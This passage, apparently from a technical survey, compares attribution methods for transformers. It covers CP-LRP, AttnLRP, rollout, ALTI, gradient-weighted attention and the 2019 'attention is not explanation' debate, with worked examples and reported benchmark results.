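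Ali and colleagues checked this on trained transformers by comparing the sum of each input's scores with the model's output. For a model that classifies images of digits, the gradient-times-input sums were almost anticorrelated with the outputs, so a higher output tended to come with a lower sum.

### CP-LRP: fixed attention weights

Their remedy, which later papers call CP-LRP, is to treat the attention weights as constants while computing the explanation. An attention head then becomes an ordinary weighted sum of value vectors, and the epsilon rule applies (here with ε = 0):

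R(vⱼ) = Σᵢ wᵢⱼvⱼ / oᵢ · R(oᵢ)

In the example, "effusion" receives a relevance of 0.88 and "ambulatory" receives −0.12. The query and the keys receive none. CP-LRP treats the divisor in normalization as a constant, a rule GIM later adopted.

Ali and colleagues give two reasons for fixing the attention weights. It restores conservation, and the same approach had already worked for the gates of recurrent networks, where earlier researchers had also justified it theoretically. They then tested the two rules separately and together on nine datasets. In one test, they started from a text of unknown-word tokens, put the original tokens back in order of relevance and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. Higher is better. These are the results for movie reviews (IMDB), single sentences from reviews (SST-2) and emotions in tweets:

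| Method | IMDB | SST-2 | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.516 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 |
| Fixed attention weights only | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 |
| Fixed normalization only | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 |
| Both (CP-LRP) | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 |

Most of the gain comes from the normalization rule. Once that rule is in place, holding the attention weights constant adds between 0.001 and 0.015 on the nine datasets. In a second test, which removed the least relevant parts first, gradient-times-input did slightly worse than a random ranking on a dataset of molecules, with an error of 2.06 compared with 1.95. Holding only the attention weights constant did not help (2.08), but holding only the normalization factor constant lowered the error to 1.65.

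### AttnLRP: relevance for queries and keys

In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) argue that CP-LRP's scores are less faithful because it cannot explain anything inside the queries and keys. Their method, AttnLRP, propagates relevance through both factors of every product and through the softmax.

At a product, each factor gets half. For attention weights times values, this gives

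R(wᵢⱼ) = ½ Σₚ wᵢⱼvⱼₚ / oᵢₚ · R(oᵢₚ)

R(vⱼₚ) = ½ Σᵢ wᵢⱼvⱼₚ / oᵢₚ · R(oᵢₚ)

where p runs over the components of the vectors, and the tiny ε in the denominator is left out. The same rule later splits the relevance of an attention score between the query and the key. Achtibat and colleagues derive the equal split in two ways, one of which uses Shapley values. If either factor is 0, the product is 0, so both factors are equally necessary. This derivation quietly brings back a reference input of zero.

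At the softmax, the rule is

R(sⱼ) = sⱼ · (R(wⱼ) − wⱼ Σₖ R(wₖ))

AttnLRP's softmax rule deliberately does not pass all the relevance back to the attention scores. When all the scores are 0, the softmax still outputs equal weights, so part of its output doesn't come from the scores. AttnLRP assigns the relevance for this part to an imaginary bias term and counts it as conserved.

Earlier LRP variants forced all the relevance through the softmax. This can give relevance to an attention score of exactly 0, and the next rule divides by that 0. In a LLaMA 2 model that answered a question about Mount Everest, such variants produced relevance values of up to 10¹⁵ in magnitude, compared with at most about 4 for AttnLRP and CP-LRP.

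CP-LRP and AttnLRP both treat the divisor in normalization layers as a constant. CP-LRP introduced this rule as a practical fix, and Achtibat and colleagues show that it also follows from a Taylor expansion around the zero vector.

For the example head, the methods give these scores (rounded):

| Method | Value of "effusion" | Value of "ambulatory" | Key of "effusion" | Query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
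| Gradient-times-input | 0.88 | −0.12 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1.60 |
| CP-LRP | 0.88 | −0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| AttnLRP | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

AttnLRP's total is 0.17 below the output, which is the share that the softmax assigned to the imaginary constant.

### The evidence offered for AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens or pixels in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's logit. A larger area is better. A random ranking should score about 0, because reversing a random order gives another random order. They used 4,000 texts for each language task and 3,200 images.

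| Method | LLaMA 2, movie reviews | LLaMA 2, next word on Wikipedia | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 1.54 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 2.53 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 6.19 |

About half of AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP on LLaMA 2 comes from its attention rules, and the rest comes from its feed-forward rules. LLaMA 2's feed-forward layers also multiply signals, a case the CP-LRP paper does not discuss. Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP to these products by holding one factor fixed, then replaced its rules with their own in stages. Changing only the attention rules raised the score on movie reviews from 1.72 to 2.09, and changing the feed-forward rules as well raised it to 2.50. On Wikipedia, the same changes raised the score from 7.85 to 9.49 and then to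 10.93.

AttnLRP's attention rules account for very little of its advantage over CP-LRP in the vision transformer. For this model, AttnLRP uses the gamma rule, a modified epsilon rule that reduces noise by giving extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the unit's total. When CP-LRP also uses the gamma rule, its score rises from 2.53 to 6.06, close to AttnLRP's 6.19. Achtibat and colleagues advise skipping the softmax in vision transformers if speed matters.

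Another test used questions about short passages and checked whether the top-scored token was part of the answer people had marked. For Mixtral 8x7b, which routes each token to a few of its subnetworks, it was in 96% of AttnLRP's explanations and 50% of CP-LRP's. For Flan-T5-XL, which has no such routing, the figures were 94% and 91%. The paper acknowledges that this test measures plausibility. In one example, where the question is what country Normandy is in, AttnLRP gives the highest score to "France" and CP-LRP to "Normandy". Most people would prefer "France", but a model could hardly answer the question without using "Normandy".

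### LRP as an altered backward pass

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves that both methods reduce to gradient-times-input with a few changes to backpropagation, so neither needs special code for each layer.

For a weighted sum, the proof takes one line. Write the relevance of a unit as its value times some number g, so R(zⱼ) = zⱼ · g(zⱼ). If mᵢⱼ is the fixed weight, the contribution cᵢⱼ is xᵢmᵢⱼ, and the epsilon rule with ε = 0 becomes

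R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (xᵢmᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · zⱼ · g(zⱼ) = xᵢ · Σⱼ mᵢⱼ g(zⱼ)

The zⱼ cancels. What remains is the input times a sum that ordinary backpropagation computes anyway, with g in place of the gradient. Only the other operations need changes:

| Operation | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Divisor held constant | Divisor held constant |
| Attention weights × values | Weights held constant | Gradient halved |
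| Softmax | No gradient | Ordinary gradient |
| Queries × keys | No gradient | Gradient halved |

For smooth activation functions such as GELU, which multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1, current versions of both methods hold that factor constant. In PyTorch, a programmer does all this by "detaching" a quantity, which leaves its value unchanged but stops the gradient from flowing through it. To halve the gradient of a product, the programmer can write the product as the sum of two halves and detach one. Arras and colleagues found that computing AttnLRP this way was faster than using the software released with the method, almost twice as fast for BERT and about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast for LLaMA-3.2 1B.

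The table also shows that AttnLRP treats attention and normalization exactly as GIM does with a softmax temperature of 1, so it has the same weakness when the gradient at the softmax vanishes. In the previous section's example of two notes with equal values, the head's output is about 1. AttnLRP gives each note 0.25 through its value and about 0.002 through its attention score. The other half of the relevance goes to the imaginary constant. CP-LRP instead gives each note 0.5.

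### Credit for a token's position

The original transformer adds a position vector to each embedding, while LLaMA and many other recent models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier LRP methods ignored this positional information and so lost part of the relevance.

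Where the model adds a position vector Pᵢ to an embedding Eᵢ, they apply the epsilon rule to the sum:

R(Pᵢ) = Pᵢ / (Pᵢ + Eᵢ + ε) · R(Pᵢ + Eᵢ)

If one component of the embedding is 3 and the same component of the position vector is 1, the position vector gets a quarter of that component's relevance. Counting only the embedding's share would lose this quarter. CP-LRP avoided the loss by treating the sum of both vectors as the input, but this did not separate their shares.

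With rotary encoding, position affects the output only through queries and keys, so CP-LRP cannot assign it any relevance. Bakish and colleagues build on AttnLRP instead. They treat the rotation as the product of a rotation matrix and a query or key, and assign half of the relevance to the matrix. A token's final score is the sum of only the positive relevance of its embedding and of its position in every layer.

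On LLaMA 2 7B with movie reviews, restoring tokens in order of relevance gave an area under the curve of 0.779 for AttnLRP and 0.796 with the position rules added. Relevance from positions alone gave 0.771, almost as high as AttnLRP. On multiple-choice questions with LLaMA 3 8B, the scores were 0.365 for AttnLRP, 0.374 for positions alone and 0.377 for the combination. On images, the position scores covered whole objects more evenly, while AttnLRP's scores were concentrated in scattered patches.

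It isn't clear how much of this is about position. The equal split gives the rotation as much relevance as the query or key it rotates, whether or not token order matters for the prediction. "Position" scores in a rotary model are therefore closer to a measure of each token's role in directing attention. How the scores are added up also matters a great deal. Without separate positive totals for each layer, the area on movie reviews fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below that of AttnLRP without any position rules. The comparisons on language models include no random ranking, so it is hard to tell how good 0.771 is.

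### The dispute over the softmax

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, October 2025) objects to two of AttnLRP's rules, the one for products and the one for the softmax.

Their example for products is 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. A program multiplies two numbers at a time, so equal splitting gives different results depending on the order. If it computes (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 gets 12 and the product 2 × 3 gets 12, which is split into 6 for the 2 and 6 for the 3. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 gets 12, and the 3 and the 4 get 6 each.

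| Method | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal splitting, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal splitting, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

With integrated gradients, the gradient with respect to the factor 2 at a point α on the path is 3α · 4α = 12α². Its average over the path is 4, so the factor gets an attribution of 4 × 2 = 8. The other factors also get 8 by the same calculation. Leave-one-out gives each factor 24, since setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

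Equal splitting thus violates implementation invariance, because a factor's share depends on how many multiplications lie between it and the output. AttnLRP's derivation also covers products of three or more factors and would give each factor 8 here, but only if the software treats the three numbers as a single product.

Standard attention applies a softmax between its two matrix products, so a programmer can't regroup them. You et al. therefore tested linear attention, which has no softmax and can be computed as either (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV), where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, and ran it both ways with the same weights. The network classified 85% of the digits correctly.

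| Method | Correlation between the two versions | Correlation with leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 and −0.07 |

AttnLRP's scores changed with the order of multiplication although the network's function did not, which violates implementation invariance. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions but agreed with leave-one-out even less than AttnLRP did, so implementation invariance doesn't ensure that a method's scores match the effect of removing a feature. It is still unknown how much AttnLRP's violation matters in practice for ordinary transformers.

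The softmax objection led You and colleagues to test attribution methods on BERT models that others had fine-tuned on movie-review sentences (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). They hid one token at a time, recorded the change in the predicted class's logit, and correlated these leave-one-out scores with each method's attribution scores. They also removed tokens in order of relevance, as Achtibat and colleagues had done, and took the difference between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first results. On IMDB they removed blocks of 16 tokens to save time.

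| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: removal difference | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: removal difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP has the better removal difference, which combines two tests. AttnLRP's ranking lowers the logit faster when the most relevant tokens are removed first, while CP-LRP's ranking preserves it better when the least relevant are removed first. On IMDB, the two methods correlate about equally well with leave-one-out, and CP-LRP has the better removal difference.

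You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error and suggest two mechanisms. First, when the attention scores are all equal, the softmax still produces equal weights, and LRP may treat these default weights as evidence. Second, when several scores are large but similar, the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of removing a token. The first mechanism is hard to reconcile with AttnLRP's formula, which gives no relevance to attention scores of 0. Both methods give relevance to the values in that case. The second mechanism resembles the vanishing gradient behind attention self-repair.

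### Which layers matter

To locate the error, You et al. switched AttnLRP to fixed attention weights in some of BERT's 12 layers. On SST, the best single layer to change was layer 10, which raised the correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.32. Changing only layer 1 or only layer 12 made no difference. Fixing the weights in layers 7 to 12 gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly better than the 0.52 from fixing them in all layers.

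On IMDB, the correlation instead peaked at 0.30 when the first seven, eight or nine layers had fixed weights. Fixing the weights in only the last two layers lowered it from 0.25 to 0.20. The finding that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers therefore holds for SST, but only partly for IMDB.

Combining AttnLRP and CP-LRP may work better than using either alone. On SST, fixing the weights in layers 3 to 12 gave a removal difference of 0.95, compared with 0.83 for AttnLRP and 0.79 for CP-LRP. But changing only layer 7 lowered the difference to 0.74, and changing only layer 10 raised it to 0.93. Because a single layer can shift the measure this much, AttnLRP's lead of 0.04 over CP-LRP is weak evidence that it is the better method.

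### What a low correlation with leave-one-out means

Leave-one-out gives too little credit to tokens that duplicate each other, as the review "It was dull and tedious" showed. Here it gives each of the two notes 0, while CP-LRP gives each 0.5 and AttnLRP gives each 0.25, so both methods' differences from leave-one-out are justified.

The BERT results support the same conclusion. Leave-one-out's ranking did worse on removal than both LRP methods, narrowly on SST and by more than half on IMDB, where the reviews are long and repetitive. Its correlations with AttnLRP (0.25) and CP-LRP (0.26) therefore don't prove either method right or wrong. The evidence against integrated gradients is stronger because it did poorly on both tests. Its scores had no correlation with leave-one-out, and its removal difference on IMDB was below 0, the average for a random ranking.

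The gap on SST is still too large to ignore, but the softmax may not be the cause. AttnLRP differs from CP-LRP in two ways. It propagates relevance through the softmax, and it halves the relevance assigned to the values. If removing a token hardly changes the other attention weights, the output loses the token's full weighted value. CP-LRP assigns this full amount, while AttnLRP assigns half of it but does not halve the relevance that bypasses attention through the residual connection. This alone could lower the correlation. You et al. acknowledge that their comparison includes both effects. Testing a version that halves the values' relevance and discards the other half would separate them.

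### What fixed attention leaves out

Because CP-LRP treats attention weights as fixed, it doesn't explain why the model attended where it did. In the example head, changing the query from 2 to 0 would give both tokens equal weight and lower the output from 0.76 to 0, yet CP-LRP gives the query a score of 0. A section heading in a patient's record might matter mostly by directing attention to the diagnosis below it, while adding little through its own value. CP-LRP would make the heading look irrelevant in that head.

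Researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to trace how concepts inside a language model lead to its answer. The original graphs also hold the attention weights and normalization divisors fixed, so they show what information moved from one position to another but not why the heads moved it.

The position results suggest that the route through queries and keys carries useful information, since scores from that route alone ranked tokens nearly as well as AttnLRP did. However, results differ between language models and images, and in the subject-verb agreement test by Arras and colleagues, which of the two methods performs better depends on the model family.

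### Relevance patching and newer rules

Some recent work applies LRP to a model's internal components instead of its input. Activation patching runs a model on one text, replaces the output of one component with its output from another text, and measures the effect. This takes a separate run for each component, whereas attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each component's change by its gradient. Relevance patching, from *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), replaces that gradient with LRP's altered gradient.

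They tested it on 100 pairs of prompts in which a model must work out who received an object, for instance after "Then, B and A went to the store. B gave a drink to". The table shows how well each estimate correlates with the effects measured by activation patching:

| Model and component | Attribution patching | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, feed-forward outputs | 0.195 | 0.992 |
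| GPT-2 small, attention outputs | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 large, feed-forward outputs | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| GPT-2 large, attention outputs | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Qwen2-7B, feed-forward outputs | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2-7B, attention outputs | 0.395 | 0.569 |

The improvement is often large, though the estimates remain rough for the largest model, Qwen2-7B. It also has little to do with the dispute over the softmax. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the fixed-attention rule as an option but did not use it in these experiments. For the GPT-2 models, they changed only normalization and the activation functions, and left the gradient through attention unchanged. Normalization also mattered more than the treatment of the softmax in the tests of CP-LRP and GIM.

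In vision, some newer rules hold attention fixed. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes gradients and LRP as a game in which two players choose routes backward from the output to the input. At an attention layer, the routes run only through the values, and the paper states that its scores explain the network given the attention pattern that occurred. On a vision transformer, a measure of how well the scores locate the object fell from 0.711 to 0.624 when the ordinary gradient was allowed to flow through the whole attention block. The settings were chosen for good localization, which may favor the fixed version. An explanation can also locate the object without reflecting what the model used.

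## Attention weights as importance scores

CP-LRP holds the attention weights fixed and assigns all the relevance to the values. A more common practice is to show users the attention weights themselves, usually as a heatmap over the words.

There are good reasons to use attention weights as importance scores. The model already computes them, so they require no extra computation. They are positive and sum to 1, which makes them easy to read as shares. They are also part of the model's computation, so a token with a weight of 0 in a head contributes nothing through that head. In the head with "effusion" and "ambulatory", "effusion" correctly gets the higher weight, 0.88 compared with 0.12.

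### Where the weights mislead

A large weight on a value near zero adds almost nothing to an attention head's output. Suppose "the" has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.01, while "effusion" has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 1. "The" contributes 0.009 and "effusion" contributes 0.1, about eleven times as much, despite having a ninth of the weight.

Attention weights are also never negative, so they don't show whether a token raises or lowers the output. "Ambulatory" lowers the head's output because its value is −1, but its weight is 0.12, so a heatmap colors it as if it supported the prediction.

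In deeper layers, a position no longer represents just one token, because earlier layers have mixed in information from other positions. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They compared the attention weights at the position used for the prediction with leave-one-out scores on 2,000 sentences. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer but only −0.11 to 0.29 in the other five.

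Finally, different weights can give the same prediction. With the two notes about one effusion, the head's output is 1 whether it splits its weight between them or puts it all on one. In the second case, a heatmap would make the other note look irrelevant. This objection set off a well-known debate in 2019.

### The debate of 2019

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer on ten datasets, including movie reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. It first compared the attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores. The rank correlations were about 0.44 with gradients and 0.34 with leave-one-out scores on movie reviews, but only 0.07 and 0.06 on one class of newsgroup posts. In a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer, the correlations between attention and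 gradients were much higher, at 0.50 to 0.79. That fits the objection about mixing, since a recurrent network also blends neighboring words before it attends to them.

Next, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times without changing the rest of the network. Many predictions barely changed, even when one word had originally received most of the weight. Discharge summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these summaries are such strong evidence that the prediction changes sharply when attention shifts to other words.

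Jain and Wallace also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the network's own but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative movie review, the network had put most weight on "waste". They found weights that favored "was" instead, and the output was 0.01 with both sets of weights. They concluded that people should not treat standard attention weights as explanations. They conceded that gradients are not the ground truth, that the trained attention layer might never produce the alternative weights, and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations.

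Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the evidence from the search for alternative attention weights. A network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, whereas the search overwrites those weights separately for each text. An average movie review has 179 tokens, so the search can adjust 179 numbers to preserve a single output, which makes its success unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

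They ran four tests of their own on recurrent networks:

- They fixed all the weights to be equal and retrained. On two news datasets, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) fell by less than 0.01. Attention can't explain much there because the network barely needs it. On diabetes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They trained eight networks from different random starting points. The weights stayed similar on short movie-review sentences but varied widely for patients without diabetes, although nobody had tried to make them differ.
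- They gave the attention weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context.
- They trained a whole second network, the adversary, to copy the first one's predictions while attending to different words.

The adversary worked. On movie reviews, it matched the original's accuracy with clearly different weights, although they were less extreme than those from the text-by-text search. But its weights were usually poor guides for the simple network, as the F1 scores show:

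| Source of the simple network's weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a model's predictions depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They also concluded that adversarial models, which make similar predictions with different attention weights, should worry anyone who looks to attention for a single faithful explanation.

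Their strongest result, in the table, shows that the original attention weights contain information about which words are useful for the task, but not that the recurrent network relied on those words. This makes it weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems, and ROAR has the same limitation.

The adversary is a different network, so it doesn't prove that attention is unfaithful either. One network could rely on the first effusion note and another on the second, and both heatmaps would be accurate. The shuffling experiment is better evidence that attention is unfaithful, because it changes only the weights. If shuffling them hardly changes the output, the output didn't depend much on how the attention was distributed.

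Yadav and Subbian (2025) repeated the random-start test on a much larger scale in *When Attention Fails*, training 1,000 versions of one attention-based recurrent network to predict deaths and severity groups from clinical time series. For the same patient, the versions attended to different measurements at different times. Yadav and Subbian judge attention unreliable for clinical decisions. Some of the versions may in fact have used different entries, since records are repetitive. But a doctor reads a heatmap to learn about the patient, and a heatmap that depends on the random start of training is poor evidence about the patient.

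### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema's remedy for mixing is attention rollout, which traces the weights back to the input tokens. It averages the weights of all heads in a layer into one matrix W, with a row for each position that attends and a column for each position that it attends to. The residual connection also carries each position's old vector forward, so rollout counts it as half of the result:

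A = 0.5 · W + 0.5 · I

Here I is the identity matrix, in which each position attends only to itself. Multiplying these matrices from the last layer L down to the first gives the share of each input token at each final position:

R = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁

Take two layers and the tokens "effusion" and "ambulatory". Each cell gives the share from "effusion", then the share from "ambulatory":

| Position | W₁ | A₁ | W₂ | A₂ | Rollout |
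|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| effusion | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.69, 0.31 |
| ambulatory | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45, 0.55 |

If the model predicts from the first position, the last layer's raw weights rank "ambulatory" above "effusion", 0.70 to 0.30. Rollout reverses the order, giving "effusion" a share of 0.65 · 0.90 + 0.35 · 0.30 = 0.69. The second term arises because the second position already contained some information from "effusion" when the last layer attended to it.

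In the verb task, rollout's correlation with leave-one-out was 0.71 in the last layer, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. However, raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, almost as high as rollout in the last. On a sentiment model, the correlation with gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention, so neither was much use by that measure. Abnar and Zuidema also tried attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow from each token. It did about as well as rollout or somewhat better, but it is far slower on long texts.

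Rollout still ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward layers, and it gives the same scores no matter which output is being explained. In models that generate text, it also favors early tokens, because later tokens can attend to earlier ones but earlier tokens can't attend to later ones. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information along, not of how the model's internal vectors change.

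### Weighting by the values

A simple way to take the values into account is to multiply each weight by the length of its value vector. In the example with "the" and "effusion", this gives 0.009 for "the" and 0.1 for "effusion", so "effusion" scores higher, as it should.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, build on a fuller version by Kobayashi and colleagues. It writes the output yᵢ of attention, residual connection and normalization as a sum of one vector Tᵢ(xⱼ) per token j, plus a constant. The length of each vector is that token's contribution:

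cᵢⱼ = ‖Tᵢ(xⱼ)‖₂

Length ignores direction, however. Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors (2, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). The last two cancel, so the output is (2, 0), but they have the greatest lengths. Ferrando and colleagues' method, ALTI, instead measures how close each vector is to the output:

cᵢⱼ = max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − ‖yᵢ − Tᵢ(xⱼ)‖₁) / Σₖ max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − ‖yᵢ − Tᵢ(xₖ)‖₁)

The norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's components. The first token gets 2 − 0 = 2, and the other two get 0 because 2 − 5 is negative. Dividing by the total gives final contributions of 1, 0 and 0. ALTI then multiplies the contribution matrices across layers, as rollout does with attention weights.

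Whether 1, 0 and 0 are the right scores depends on whether the canceling tokens are removed together or one at a time. Removing both would leave the output unchanged, but removing only one would move it to (2, 3) or (2, −3).

In tests on BERT, ALTI had the highest comprehensiveness on all four datasets, and plain rollout the lowest:

| Method | Review sentences | Yelp reviews | Movie reviews | Verb agreement |
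|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Rollout with vector lengths | 0.174 | 0.118 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.111 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.255 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

The table suggests that the content of a token's value vector matters at least as much as the path attention takes. The comparison includes no random ranking, so it doesn't show whether rollout does better than chance. ALTI's scores also have no sign, and they explain the final vector at the prediction position rather than the choice of one class over another.

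### Gradient-weighted attention

The gradient of a class's score with respect to an attention weight shows whether increasing that weight would raise or lower the score. Serrano and Smith tested gradient-based rankings in 2019 by removing words in order of importance and recording how soon the model's decision changed. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that attention weights combined with their gradients ranked words better than the weights alone.

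Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, extend the idea across layers. For each layer, they multiply every attention weight by its gradient, set negative products to 0 and average over the heads:

Ā = mean over heads of (∂y/∂W ⊙ W)⁺

Here y is the output for the class to explain, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ⁺ sets negative entries to 0. They start with R = I and update it from the first layer to the last:

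R ← R + Ā · R

The row of R for the prediction position contains the attribution scores.

In the example head, the gradient for each weight is the token's value, 1 or −1. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 0.88 and −0.12, the same relevance that CP-LRP gives the two values. The clipping then turns −0.12 into 0, so "ambulatory" looks irrelevant even though it lowered the output.

The method also works when two notes repeat each other. It takes the gradient at the attention weight, after the softmax, so each note gets 0.5 · 1 = 0.5 even though the gradient for its attention score is 0. This only partly helps in a deep model, because gradients for the lower layers still pass through the softmax of every layer above.

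An earlier method by the same team is easy to confuse with this one, partly because both appeared at conferences in 2021. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) uses LRP to compute a relevance R_W for each attention weight and puts it in the place of the weight itself:

Ā = mean over heads of (∂y/∂W ⊙ R_W)⁺

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of visual explanations, reports that this earlier method beat attention-only methods on image models and a text task. But it needs an LRP rule for every layer and covers only self-attention, where a sequence attends to itself. The later method also handles models in which text attends to an image, and it needs only the attention weights and ordinary gradients. That makes it easier to add to a toolkit, and PyHealth appears to implement it.

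### How often the sign is wrong

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, checked whether the feature with the largest absolute score pushes the prediction in the direction indicated by the score's sign. They removed that feature and measured the change in the predicted class's probability. They counted a violation if the score was positive but the probability rose, or if the score was negative but the probability fell. They averaged the results over three ways of removing a feature. They tested transformers that answered questions about images, along with other models, mostly recurrent and convolutional text classifiers with an attention layer.

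| Method | Violations, other attention models | Violations, transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Weight × value length | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Rollout | – | 43.4% |
| Gradient-times-input | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Weight × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Chefer and colleagues, earlier method | – | 26.5% |
| Chefer and colleagues, later method | – | 21.2% |

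On transformers, raw attention was barely better than random scores at this, but it did find influential features, with a comprehensiveness of 0.136 compared with 0.028 for random scores. The later method by Chefer and colleagues reached 0.318.

That method never gives a negative score, so its advantage must come from keeping harmful features out of first place, not from labeling them correctly. An ablation on three datasets supports this. Multiplying the weights by the gradient's size alone lowered violations on Yelp reviews from 31% to 15%. Using the sign alone lowered them to 16%, and using both lowered them to 2%.

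The test has a weakness when features are redundant. Removing one of two equivalent notes barely changes the probability, but the test counts even a tiny accidental rise as a full violation.

### Agreement with DeepLIFT

Jain and Wallace's correlation experiment, the part of their work that Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted, depends on the assumption that other methods are a suitable standard for judging attention. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) examined that assumption with newer methods, including DeepLIFT. They used raw attention weights for a recurrent network and attention rollout for DistilBERT, a small transformer, and measured rank correlations on 500 texts per dataset for each of three training runs.

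| Dataset | Recurrent: attention and DeepLIFT | Recurrent: integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | DistilBERT: rollout and DeepLIFT | DistilBERT: integrated gradients and DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Review sentences | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Duplicate questions | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

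Attention agrees poorly with DeepLIFT on both models. But on the transformer, DeepLIFT agrees even less with integrated gradients than with attention, although integrated gradients also compares the input with a reference input. DeepLIFT agrees moderately there only with DeepSHAP (0.45 to 0.60), which is built on it. Rejecting attention because of low agreement would therefore mean rejecting DeepLIFT too. Neely and colleagues used Captum's DeepLIFT with the padding token as the reference input, so Captum's handling of attention layers may account for part of the disagreement.

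They recommend that researchers stop judging attention by rank correlation, because agreement is low among all the methods and the measure counts every token, including the many that hardly matter. In one example, most methods highlighted roughly the same words, yet the average correlation was 0.01. They suggest having people check whether explanations match their intuition, but that measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

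### Learning which heads count

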